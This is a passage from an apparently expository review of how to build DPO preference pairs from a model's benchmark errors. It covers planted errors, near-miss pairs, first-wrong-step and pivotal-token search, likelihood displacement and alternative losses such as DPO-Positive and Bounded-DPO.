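| Correctness and logic | 79.8 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| All three | 75.4 | 56.5 | 60.2 | 70.2 |

Planted errors worked better than UltraFeedback's rejected answers, which came from other models and were sometimes as good as the chosen ones. Rao and colleagues conclude that a developer should plant the errors that are most common in the target task. Their results support this only for TruthfulQA, where hallucinations helped more than the other single types. Errors of no specified type gave the best MATH score. Correctness errors (which include miscalculations) and logic errors each lowered the GSM8K score, yet mixing the two gave the best GSM8K score. This difference is hard to explain unless scores vary by several points from one training run to the next. Llama3-8B's average score rose, mostly because of TruthfulQA, but its GSM8K score fell from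 75.1 to 72.2 and its score on a general reasoning test from 68.5 to 62.9.

In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted errors typical of one profession. They took questions from the public question-and-answer pages of two European financial regulators, had two large models answer each one, and had three judge models score the answers. They kept the 359 questions on which all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one strongly preferred it. The researchers then altered the rejected answers in one of four ways: naming the wrong law, naming the wrong article of the right law, citing a version of a provision that was not in force, or inserting an invented claim.

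Training Llama 3.2-3B with DPO on each type of error separately barely changed its performance. On 100 test questions, the judges' average score rose from 1.96 out of 5 to between 1.99 and 2.03. Training on wrong laws gave the highest score, and only that training improved citation accuracy, from 0.245 to 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps a small model can learn from a few hundred pairs which law applies, but not individual articles. The differences are too small to rank the error types with confidence, and the gains stated in the paper don't quite match its own scores.

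None of these experiments compares the model's own errors with planted ones on the same questions, with everything else equal. The argument for using the model's own errors is still strong enough to make them the default for a benchmark with a reliable grader. Planted errors are more useful for skills where the model fails too rarely to supply samples, or fails in ways the grader can't detect.

### How far apart the two answers should be

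Two answers can differ in quality or in wording, and advice about one kind of difference doesn't apply to the other. For example, the correct solution "60 − 17 = 43" and the wrong one "60 − 17 = 53" are far apart in quality but differ by a single digit.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, which they call the delta, even when it already writes better answers than either one. They first showed the effect by counting bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 per answer on average, and 4.4 after learning to imitate answers with three. But DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two taught it to use more headings, and it went far beyond either example, to 81.1 per answer, making nearly every word a heading. Preferring two to three cut the number to 1.1, while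 pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1.

The main experiment used seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, the researchers built a dataset in which the larger model's answer was always the chosen one. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap for a dataset was the difference between the two models' average ratings. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, an early version of Tülu 3, on each dataset and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks.

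The trained model's score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked answers from much stronger models, gave an average of 63.0.

Three datasets fit the pattern less well. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made the trained model worse. In both cases, the chosen and rejected answers became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than anything the trained model writes, because training then pushes it away from good behaviour. Preferring the 1.5-billion model's answers to the 0.5-billion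 model's did help, but less than expected from the gap between them, perhaps because even the chosen answers were much worse than the trained model's own.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the gap's size from that of the rejected answer's quality, because for a given chosen model, the only way to narrow the gap was to use a stronger model for the rejected answers. Rejecting good answers may be what hurts, rather than the small gap. The gains also level off once the gap is wide enough, which helps to explain why Pan and colleagues found that the quality of rejected answers hardly matters.

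The right and wrong answers in a pair built from a benchmark error normally differ enough in quality already, so there is little reason to look for a wrong answer worse than 77. The exception is a tied pair, where the grader has rejected a right answer. Extreme errors can even remove almost all the benefit of training. Rao and colleagues had the model plant errors at four levels of severity. Its average score rose from 64.3 to 66.4 with minor errors, 67.4 with moderate ones and 68.5 with major ones, but only to 64.4 when the rejected answers were almost entirely wrong. But all four levels lowered accuracy on GSM8K, so the best level for general use may not be best for arithmetic.

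The case for near misses is about the other kind of distance. As with a minimal correction, the two answers differ in little except the mistake. *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) applied this idea to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions mentioned earlier. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers made near misses by altering the correct grid slightly, for instance by shifting everything to one side, thinning the shapes or removing small objects. For one of their six benchmarks, they also altered the program behind the puzzle so that it followed a similar but wrong rule.

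The paper trained three small models that had already learned from correct grids. Its headline gain of 2.48 points uses whichever type of near miss worked best for each model and benchmark. Individual ways of altering the grid gained 1.7 to 2.0 points on average across five of the benchmarks. Much of that came from ARCcommunity, where the steps between scores suggest a test of only about 46 puzzles. Without it, the gain from the best type falls from 2.0 to 1.3 points. One puzzle shows how a near miss can help. The untrained Llama model left some gaps unfilled, much like the rejected grids that had small filled areas removed, and the trained model filled them all.

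When GPT-5.4 wrote near misses by editing the rules, its edits fell into a few recurring types. All three models did worse with 200 edited puzzles than with 100 or 400, and Yang and colleagues think the models learned to avoid those few patterns. The drop was at most one point on a 400-puzzle test and could be chance, but planted errors are still worth checking for repetition.

The experiment shows that near misses can work, but not that they work better than distant errors, because none of the reported training sets used distant ones. *PORT* provides some indirect evidence that near misses work better. In Lahlou and colleagues' data, some rejected steps had corrupted digits but kept the exact wording of the chosen step, while others came from another model and had both wrong digits and different wording. Both models they trained did better with the rejected steps that kept the wording.

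Hwang and colleagues did the opposite in their ordinary DPO runs, pairing each correct solution with the wrong one that differed from it most. They followed earlier work on the risk that training on very similar answers also lowers the probability of the chosen one. That risk depends on the loss, which the next section covers. If the loss can prevent it, the best pair for most benchmark errors has two answers that differ clearly in correctness and as little as possible otherwise.

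### Which questions give pairs, and how many

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and writes $k$ independent samples, the chance that it gets some right and some wrong, and so provides a pair, is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer to pair is 34% for a question the model gets right 5% of the time, 99% at a success rate of 50%, 57% at 90%, and 22% at 97%. The pairs therefore come mostly from questions of medium difficulty.

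Taking more samples per question produces pairs from easier questions. With 30 samples, about 60% of the questions with a 97% success rate would give a pair. But at the 8% false rejection rate used earlier, 72% of the answers rejected on such questions would be correct. A developer who samples heavily to find rare errors should have a second grader check the rejected answers.

The next decision is how many pairs to take from each question. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives the pens question 15 pairs, a question with four right and four wrong answers 16, and one with seven right and one wrong only 7, so the questions on which the model is least consistent get extra weight. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided that by drawing one pair per question at random, while Pang and colleagues made ten pairs for each question. Hwang and colleagues removed duplicate solutions and used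 each remaining solution only once, which would give the pens question at most three pairs.

Pairing the same chosen answer with more rejected ones doesn't reliably improve accuracy. When Lahlou and colleagues used three rejected answers instead of one, accuracy with corrupted digits rose only from 58.9% to 59.3%. It fell from 56.1% to 54.5% with steps generated by Llama-7B, and from 53.7% to 51.4% with steps generated by Gemma-2B.

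A small cap on pairs per question also limits the damage from a bad reference answer, which could otherwise produce a dozen reversed pairs. For the pens question, two pairs would be enough, one rejecting a 77 and one rejecting the 53. Drawing the rejected answer at random would pick 77 two times out of three, in line with how often the model makes that mistake. Taking one pair per distinct error instead gives rare errors as much weight as common ones, which makes sense if the developer wants to cover every kind of mistake.

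### Length and format

If the solutions ending in 43 take 30 words and those ending in 77 take 60 because they repeat the question first, the model can lower the DPO loss just by writing shorter answers. Nothing in the labels shows that the developer cared about the subtraction and not the length. In the experiment with bold headings, a consistent difference of one heading was enough to ruin the layout of every answer.

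The opposite pattern, in which rejected answers are shorter, is just as risky. Rao and colleagues noticed that answers with planted hallucinations were often much shorter. If a rejected answer is short because it leaves out the reasoning, the model may learn to prefer longer answers instead of learning to stop inventing facts. Judges can introduce a similar bias when they choose the labels. The three judges that Rakhmasari and colleagues used gave their highest scores to the model that wrote the longest answers and cited the most sources, even though its citations were the least accurate of any model tested.

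The length filter that Liu and colleagues used for LLM-jp-4 has a maximum ratio of 1.5, so it would exclude a pair with answers of 30 and 60 words but keep one with answers of 30 and 42. If the rejected answer were longer in every remaining pair, the model could still learn to be brief. A developer should therefore also count how often the chosen answer is longer. If the share is far from half, dropping some pairs from the larger group would restore the balance.

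Format needs the same check. If a wrong solution also lacks the final-answer line that the grader looks for, training may teach the model to add the line without improving its arithmetic. The benchmark score can still rise, because the grader finds more answers. MiroThinker's developers avoided this problem by requiring a rejected record to reach a valid final answer. Formatting errors can go into separate pairs in which both responses give the same correct number.

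Corrupting digits avoids both problems because replacing one digit with another preserves the text's length and layout. Another way to avoid them is to stop comparing whole answers.

### Finding the first wrong step

A wrong solution might read, "5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 17 = 53. So 53 pens are left." Only the second step contains a mistake, since the first is correct and the third follows from the second. But training on a pair that rejects the whole solution penalizes all three steps.

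Whether this does harm depends on the chosen answer. If it also begins with exactly "5 × 12 = 60", that step adds the same amount to both logarithms in the DPO loss and cancels out. If it begins "Five packs hold 60 pens" instead, nothing cancels, and training lowers the probability of a true statement along with the false one. Rejecting the last step may also make the model less likely to draw the right conclusion from the previous line.

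Hwang and colleagues designed SELF-EXPLORE to reject only the first wrong step. It needs no person or second model to find that step.

1. The method takes a wrong solution and divides it into steps.
2. After each step, the model writes four completions at a temperature of 0.7, and the grader checks their final answers.
3. The first step from which none of the four reaches the right answer counts as the first error.
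4. The question and all the steps before the error become the new prompt. The faulty step alone is the rejected answer, and a successful completion from the same prompt is the chosen one.

For the solution above, the model first continues from "5 × 12 = 60". If each completion from there has a 5/8 chance of being right, the chance that all four fail is (3/8)⁴, or about 2%. At least one will almost certainly reach 43, so the search moves on to the next step. From "60 − 17 = 53", nearly every completion will end in 53, and the search stops. The new prompt is the question followed by "5 × 12 = 60." The chosen answer is "60 − 17 = 43. So 43 pens are left" and the rejected answer is "60 − 17 = 53."

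If the first step is wrong, the method uses the original correct solution as the chosen answer. If it finds no step that rules out recovery, it drops the wrong solution, since the model could still have reached the correct answer.

The researchers tested different ways of building the pairs with DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Chosen | Rejected | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | Whole solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
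| Next correct step | First wrong step | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Correct completion | First wrong step and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Correct completion | First wrong step | 78.5% | 37.7% |

Rejecting only the wrong step worked best, provided that the chosen answer continued to the end. The chosen text in those pairs is usually much longer than the rejected text, so the model could learn simply to prefer longer text. But matching the lengths by keeping only one correct step gave worse results, so length matching isn't always worth the information it removes. Matching may matter less here because the rejected text is a fragment, not a complete short answer.

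The search finds steps from which the model fails, but these steps aren't always wrong. On a hard problem where the model succeeds only 20% of the time from a sound step, all four completions fail 41% of the time, so the method will often reject good reasoning. This may be one reason why the average gain over supervised fine-tuning across three models was 2.9 points on MATH, compared with 11.6 on GSM8K. Hwang and colleagues also attribute the smaller gain to the model's weak exploration on MATH. More completions should reduce these errors, but with Mistral-7B, using 8, 16 or 32 didn't improve on four. The search can also miss a real mistake if the model corrects it in one of the completions.

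### Pivotal token search

A mistake can be traced to a single token within a step. The solution ending in 53 goes wrong at the first digit after "60 − 17 =". A solution ending in 77 goes wrong earlier, when the model writes a plus instead of a minus. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, call such tokens pivotal, meaning that they sharply change the chance of a correct final answer. Their method for finding these tokens, pivotal token search, helped train Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model phi-4.

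The search estimates the chance of success at any point in a solution by having the model complete the text from there many times and counting how many completions the grader accepts. Doing this after every token would take a lot of computation, so the search starts by comparing the chance of success at the beginning and end of the solution. If the two differ by less than a set threshold, it stops. Otherwise it splits the solution in two and does the same with each part, down to single tokens. A token that changes the chance of success by more than the threshold is pivotal.

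For example, suppose all eight samples for the pens question begin "5 × 12 = 60. 60" and each number and symbol is one token. Six continue with a minus, and five of those are right. The other two continue with a plus, and both are wrong.

| Text so far | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 17 = | 5/6 = 0.83 |
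| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 17 = 53 | 0 |

Over the whole solution ending in 53, the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.63 to 0. This exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the search splits the solution into "5 × 12 = 60." and "60 − 17 = 53". The first part doesn't change the chance, so the search drops it. The second part splits into "60 −", which raises the chance by 0.21, and "17 = 53", which lowers it by 0.83. Both changes exceed the threshold, so the search splits again and ends with two pivotal tokens, the minus sign and the 53.

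Each pivotal token gives a pair whose prompt is the question plus all the text before that token. The alternative tokens come from continuations the search has already sampled from that point. After "5 × 12 = 60. 60", the chosen token is "−" and the rejected one is "+". After "60 − 17 =", the chosen token is "43" and the rejected one is "53". The first pair also locates the error in the two solutions that answered 77, although the search was examining a solution that subtracted. Because each answer is one token long, length and layout can't reveal which one was chosen.

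The splitting can miss tokens. If one token raises the chance of success and another in the same part lowers it by the same amount, the chance is equal at the beginning and end of that part, so the search drops both tokens. Estimates from a few samples are also unreliable. With eight completions at each point, two estimates near 0.5 differ by about 0.25 by chance, which is more than the threshold in the example. With a hundred completions, the difference falls to about 0.07. In one illustration, Abdin and colleagues used 529 completions after every token.

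To save effort, they ran the search only on questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, because very easy and very hard questions rarely have pivotal tokens. The pens question qualifies, with a success rate of 0.63. The filter also excludes questions that the model always fails, which are the ones most likely to have wrong reference answers. But it doesn't exclude guessing, because a model that picks at random from four options succeeds 25% of the time. The pivotal token may then be just the letter of an option. More than half of the roughly 250,000 pairs came from multiple-choice questions.

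Abdin and colleagues give two arguments against comparing whole answers. First, once two solutions have diverged, comparing the probabilities of their later tokens means little, because those tokens follow different text. Second, a correct solution can contain bad choices that happened to turn out well. In their example, one token in a correct solution made success much less likely, but ordinary DPO would have strongly reinforced it because the final answer was right.

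A pivotal token isn't necessarily a mistake. In one example, two valid ways of clearing fractions from an equation led to different success rates because the model was more reliable with one of them. Training on that token is useful because it teaches the model to use the method it handles better, but the rejected token is not an error in the sense used for benchmark answers.

Phi-4's developers trained it with DPO on token pairs, then on about 850,000 pairs of whole answers that GPT-4o had labelled. They also tried each stage alone. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and ArenaHard is a chat test that a GPT-4 model grades.

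| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPQA | MATH | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| Token pairs | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| Whole-answer pairs | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Token pairs, then whole-answer pairs | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

Token pairs helped more with mathematics, while whole-answer pairs helped more with chat. On DROP, a test of reading and simple calculation, token pairs raised the score from 82.8 to 86.1, and whole-answer pairs lowered it to 71.8. The comparison favours token pairs on tasks with definite answers, but the two sets of pairs also used different questions and labels. Some of the difference may therefore come from using reference answers instead of a judge, rather than from the length of the rejected text.

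### Single actions by agents

Locating errors matters even more for agents, which can take dozens of actions to answer one question. Each of MiroThinker-1.7's preference pairs ranks one complete record of an agent's work above another, so training penalizes every sensible search in a failed record. Each of Q-Reflector's pairs, from 2026, concerned a single action on a phone screen, so the error didn't have to be located. But Q-Reflector used these pairs to train a judge of such actions, not the agent that performs them.

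To train the agent itself, a developer could adapt SELF-EXPLORE by using the record up to a certain action as the prompt, then pairing a next action that often leads to success with one that doesn't. Estimating how often an action leads to success requires restarting the agent several times from the same point. This is easy in a simulated environment or a copy of a code repository, but a live website may have changed by the second attempt, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In such cases a judge has to label the action without seeing how it would have turned out, and any mistakes it makes end up in the pairs.

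## How the training loss acts on a right and a wrong answer

When DPO trains on a correct solution ending in 43 and an incorrect one ending in 77, it often makes both less likely, although the developer expects the correct one to become more likely. This can happen because the loss decreases as long as the incorrect solution's probability falls by a larger factor.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

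Let $G_c$ be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since training began, and $G_r$ the change in the rejected answer's. These are the two logarithms in the DPO loss. The margin is $M=\beta(G_c-G_r)$, and the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(M)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\right]$$

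Each training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. The step therefore combines a push to raise the chosen answer's log-probability with an equally weighted push to lower the rejected answer's. The factor σ(−M) scales both pushes. It starts at 0.5, shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, and approaches 1 if the model increasingly favours the rejected answer, so training concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out could cause the model to degenerate.

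Adding the same amount to $G_c$ and $G_r$ changes neither the margin nor the loss. The subtraction that cancels $Z(x)$ therefore also leaves the loss with no control over how likely the chosen answer is.

Suppose β = 0.1, and training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −45 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −62. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 20) = 1.5, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.201, even though the chosen answer is now e⁵, or about 150, times less likely than before training. If the chosen answer had instead risen to −35 and the rejected one had fallen to −52, the margin and the loss would be the same, but the chosen answer would be about 150 times more likely than before training.

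### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the first outcome likelihood displacement. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, other answers must become more likely. The researchers call displacement benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

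The log-probability of −40 is for one exact text. If that text loses probability to a paraphrase that also ends in 43, the model is no worse at arithmetic. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, plain DPO raised GSM8K accuracy even though the chosen solutions became less likely, so some of the displacement must have been harmless.

The danger is greater where few answers are correct. A request for a poem has many good replies, but the only correct number after "60 − 17 =" is 43. Suppose the model gives 43 a probability of 0.6, 53 a probability of 0.3, and all other numbers a combined 0.1. Training then changes these to 0.4, 0.02 and 0.58. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, but the model now gets the subtraction wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%.

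Razin and colleagues produced such shifts with single-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while variants such as "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

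They found the same effect in a more realistic setting, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to unsafe requests, with refusals preferred to compliance. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals and a reward model had picked the winner, which makes them tied pairs, like "43" preferred to "forty-three".

### Why the chosen answer loses probability

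Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when one small step on one pair causes displacement. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. The step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\approx C\left(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)$$

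where $C$ is a positive number. The product $g_c\cdot g_r$ measures how much a change that raises one answer also raises the other. If $\lVert g_c\rVert^2=1$, $\lVert g_r\rVert^2=5$ and $g_c\cdot g_r=2$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −C and the rejected answer's by −3C. Both fall, and the margin grows.

The product equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The chosen answer therefore loses probability when

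$$\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_c\rVert}\cos\phi>1$$

This requires the chosen and rejected gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected gradient to be longer. Yuan and colleagues often observed the second condition. Much of the disagreement is over which condition matters more and which feature of a pair predicts displacement.

Pal and colleagues (2024) noticed that chosen answers lost probability when the edit distance between them and the rejected answers was small. Yuan and colleagues explain this token by token. In "Mira has 43 pens left" (chosen) and "Mira has 53 pens left" (rejected), the words before the number are the same in the same context, so the upward push from the chosen answer and the downward push from the rejected one cancel. The number 43 gains probability. The words "pens left" follow different numbers, so their pushes don't quite cancel. If the model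 gives those words a higher probability after 43 than after 53, as the analysis assumes, the downward push is stronger, and the words lose probability in the chosen answer too. The chosen answer loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

To test this, they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were only "Positive." and "Negative.", training raised the probability of the right label. Training lowered it when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lowered it more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". SELF-EXPLORE avoids a shared ending by cutting the rejected answer off at the mistake.

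**Similar hidden representations.** Razin and colleagues looked for similarity inside the model. Before each token, a language model computes a vector, its hidden representation, that determines the next prediction. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition Yuan and colleagues found, with hidden representations in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, except in the lowest-scoring groups, where the chosen answers gained probability. When the researchers ranked the pairs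 by edit distance instead, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every group.

Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to displacement in UltraFeedback. This doesn't refute the token-by-token account, because UltraFeedback pairs answers from different models, and even its closest pairs may be further apart than two solutions that differ in one digit. The high-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected answers. In a possible parallel, *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning performance declined after training that preferred short answers, and links the decline to the same coupling of gradients.

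The two groups also disagree about single tokens. Yuan and colleagues predict that the chosen token becomes more likely, but their proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues let the hidden representations change as well, which adds a term that pushes the chosen token's probability down when the model stores the two tokens as similar vectors. Their experiments also differ: one used a dataset of tweets and the other a single prompt. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, one training step on a single pair moved the probabilities of both answers as intended, but one step on a whole batch made many of the chosen answers less likely, apparently because answers related in meaning affected one another. A collapse can still follow a good first step, and Razin and colleagues reported the largest fall over a whole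 run.

**Dominance of the rejected answer.** *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this dominance to the loss itself. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability, as long as it stays above zero. The loss also becomes more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the chosen answer's. *SGDPO* (2025) compares the two sensitivities, measuring each probability relative to its starting value. In the example with log-probabilities of −45 and −62, the loss is e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability.

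That figure overstates the imbalance, because the DPO gradient gives the two log-probabilities equal weight. But unlikely tokens do tend to have larger gradients, because their log-probabilities can still change a lot, while the log-probability of a nearly certain token can hardly rise. A rejected answer full of unlikely tokens can therefore affect the update more than a chosen answer to which the model already gives high probability. When Cho and colleagues used DPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, both answers lost probability, the rejected one faster. This fits their account but doesn't rule out similarity as the cause.

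The penalty for leaving the starting model may not prevent such a collapse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The DPO loss can also be derived from a second optimization problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the training pairs. If some other answer has at least as high a reward, every best solution to that problem cuts the probability of both answers in the pair to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its starting value. For the pens question, that other answer could be another correct wording, which always exists.

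Squeezing happens when training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely. The scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on conversations. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35 and that of the chosen answers by 11.90, while that of the model's top-ranked outputs rose by 5.85. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones.

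One account describes a problem with pairs that are too similar, and another describes a problem with pairs that are too easy. Both could be right at different times in training. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing strengthens late in training, after the rejected answers have become unlikely. A model's own mistakes start out fairly likely, so squeezing should matter for them mainly in long runs. Errors planted by a developer could cause it from the beginning, because they may already be unlikely.

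### Changing the loss

The simplest remedy is the term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO to raise the chosen answer's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{n_c}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. They tried four values of α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. With the term, the chosen solutions gained probability during training instead of losing it.

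The drawback is that this push never weakens. As the margin grows, σ(−M) shrinks and so does DPO's push, but α stays fixed. Cho and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term outweighs DPO's push on the chosen answer at least tenfold, but their formula doesn't divide by length. Dividing by length gives a 40-token answer an extra push of 0.025, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start and 0.018 once the margin reaches 1.5. When they trained for a long time on a small dataset, the added term pushed the probability of the chosen answers towards 1 and moved the model far from its starting point.

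DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, penalises the model only when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[G_c-G_r-\lambda\max(0,-G_c)\right]\right)$$

Above that level, the loss is identical to DPO's, so it does nothing extra to raise the chosen answer's probability. Cho and colleagues object that a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can still outweigh the penalty. With λ = 5, if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5, the loss still decreases overall when the rejected answer's falls by more than 30.

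DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the rejected answer's change by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[G_c-f\,G_r\right]\right)$$

Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits what the loss can gain from the rejected answer. It replaces that answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities:

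$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[G_c-\log\left(\lambda e^{G_r}+1-\lambda\right)\right]\right)$$

With λ = 0.5, the rejected answer contributes at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the bracket, however unlikely it becomes. Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer keeps at least half its starting probability if training on a single pair lowers this loss at every step.

The table applies each loss to the two outcomes from the start of this section. It assumes a chosen answer of 40 tokens.

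| Loss | Before training | Both answers fall (−45, −62) | Chosen answer rises (−35, −52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | 1.693 | 1.326 | 1.076 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.201 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0.448 |

All four alternatives give a lower loss to the outcome in which the chosen answer's probability rises. At these settings, only DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO give the other outcome a higher loss than no training.

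Results on benchmarks are less clear-cut. Cho and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on reasoning pairs and measured GSM8K accuracy. Bounded-DPO scored 30.0%, DPO-Positive 29.0%, plain DPO 27.5% and DPO with the likelihood term 26.9%. They ran each configuration once, and chance could explain gaps of this size. Bounded-DPO also scored highest on a test of following instructions, beating the next best method by 0.6 to 0.8 points with both the small model and a 7-billion-parameter one. The likelihood term did not improve GSM8K accuracy here, but it helped greatly when Pang and colleagues used a much larger model and pairs of its own solutions, so a developer can't assume that the benefit will carry over.

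Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations out of 10. Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO, but raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 did. The clearest gain was in the probability of held-out chosen answers. With $f = 0.95$, each token in those answers was on average about four times as likely as after DPO.

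As $f$ falls, however, the model separates right from wrong less sharply and ranks fewer held-out pairs correctly. Weakening the rejected answer's role may also hurt generalisation, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected answers helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. DPO-Shift also doesn't always work. When Mouiche and Bahi tried it on Pythia-410M, the chosen answers' log-probability still fell by 10.6, almost as much as with DPO. Their own loss weakens the push on a rejected answer only once that answer has become unlikely. With this loss, the chosen answers' log-probability rose by about 1.2, and the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grew by about 8.5 instead of 14.5.

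### Filtering out similar pairs

A developer can instead keep the DPO loss and drop the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues adjusted their similarity score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. After training on these pairs, the models refused more unsafe requests than before. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

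This approach discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that the discarded pairs still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the weights, checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. It improved on existing methods across several model families, though each update needs many trial changes.

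For pairs built from benchmark errors, a strict similarity filter could remove the most instructive examples, such as two solutions that differ only in "43" and "53". Most of the pairs that caused the collapse in refusals had a different problem, which was that both answers were refusals. The equivalent in arithmetic is a pair in which both answers are right, and another grader can find these pairs without a similarity score. The developer can then keep pairs with similar right and wrong answers, end the rejected text at the mistake, and use a loss that penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability. During training, the developer can easily check whether any remaining displacement is benign by sampling new answers to held-out questions and counting how many are right.

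## Noisy pairs: what they do to training and how they are corrected

None of these losses corrects a wrong label. If the correct answer is 43 but a pair marks 53 as chosen and 43 as rejected, DPO and its variants train the model towards 53.

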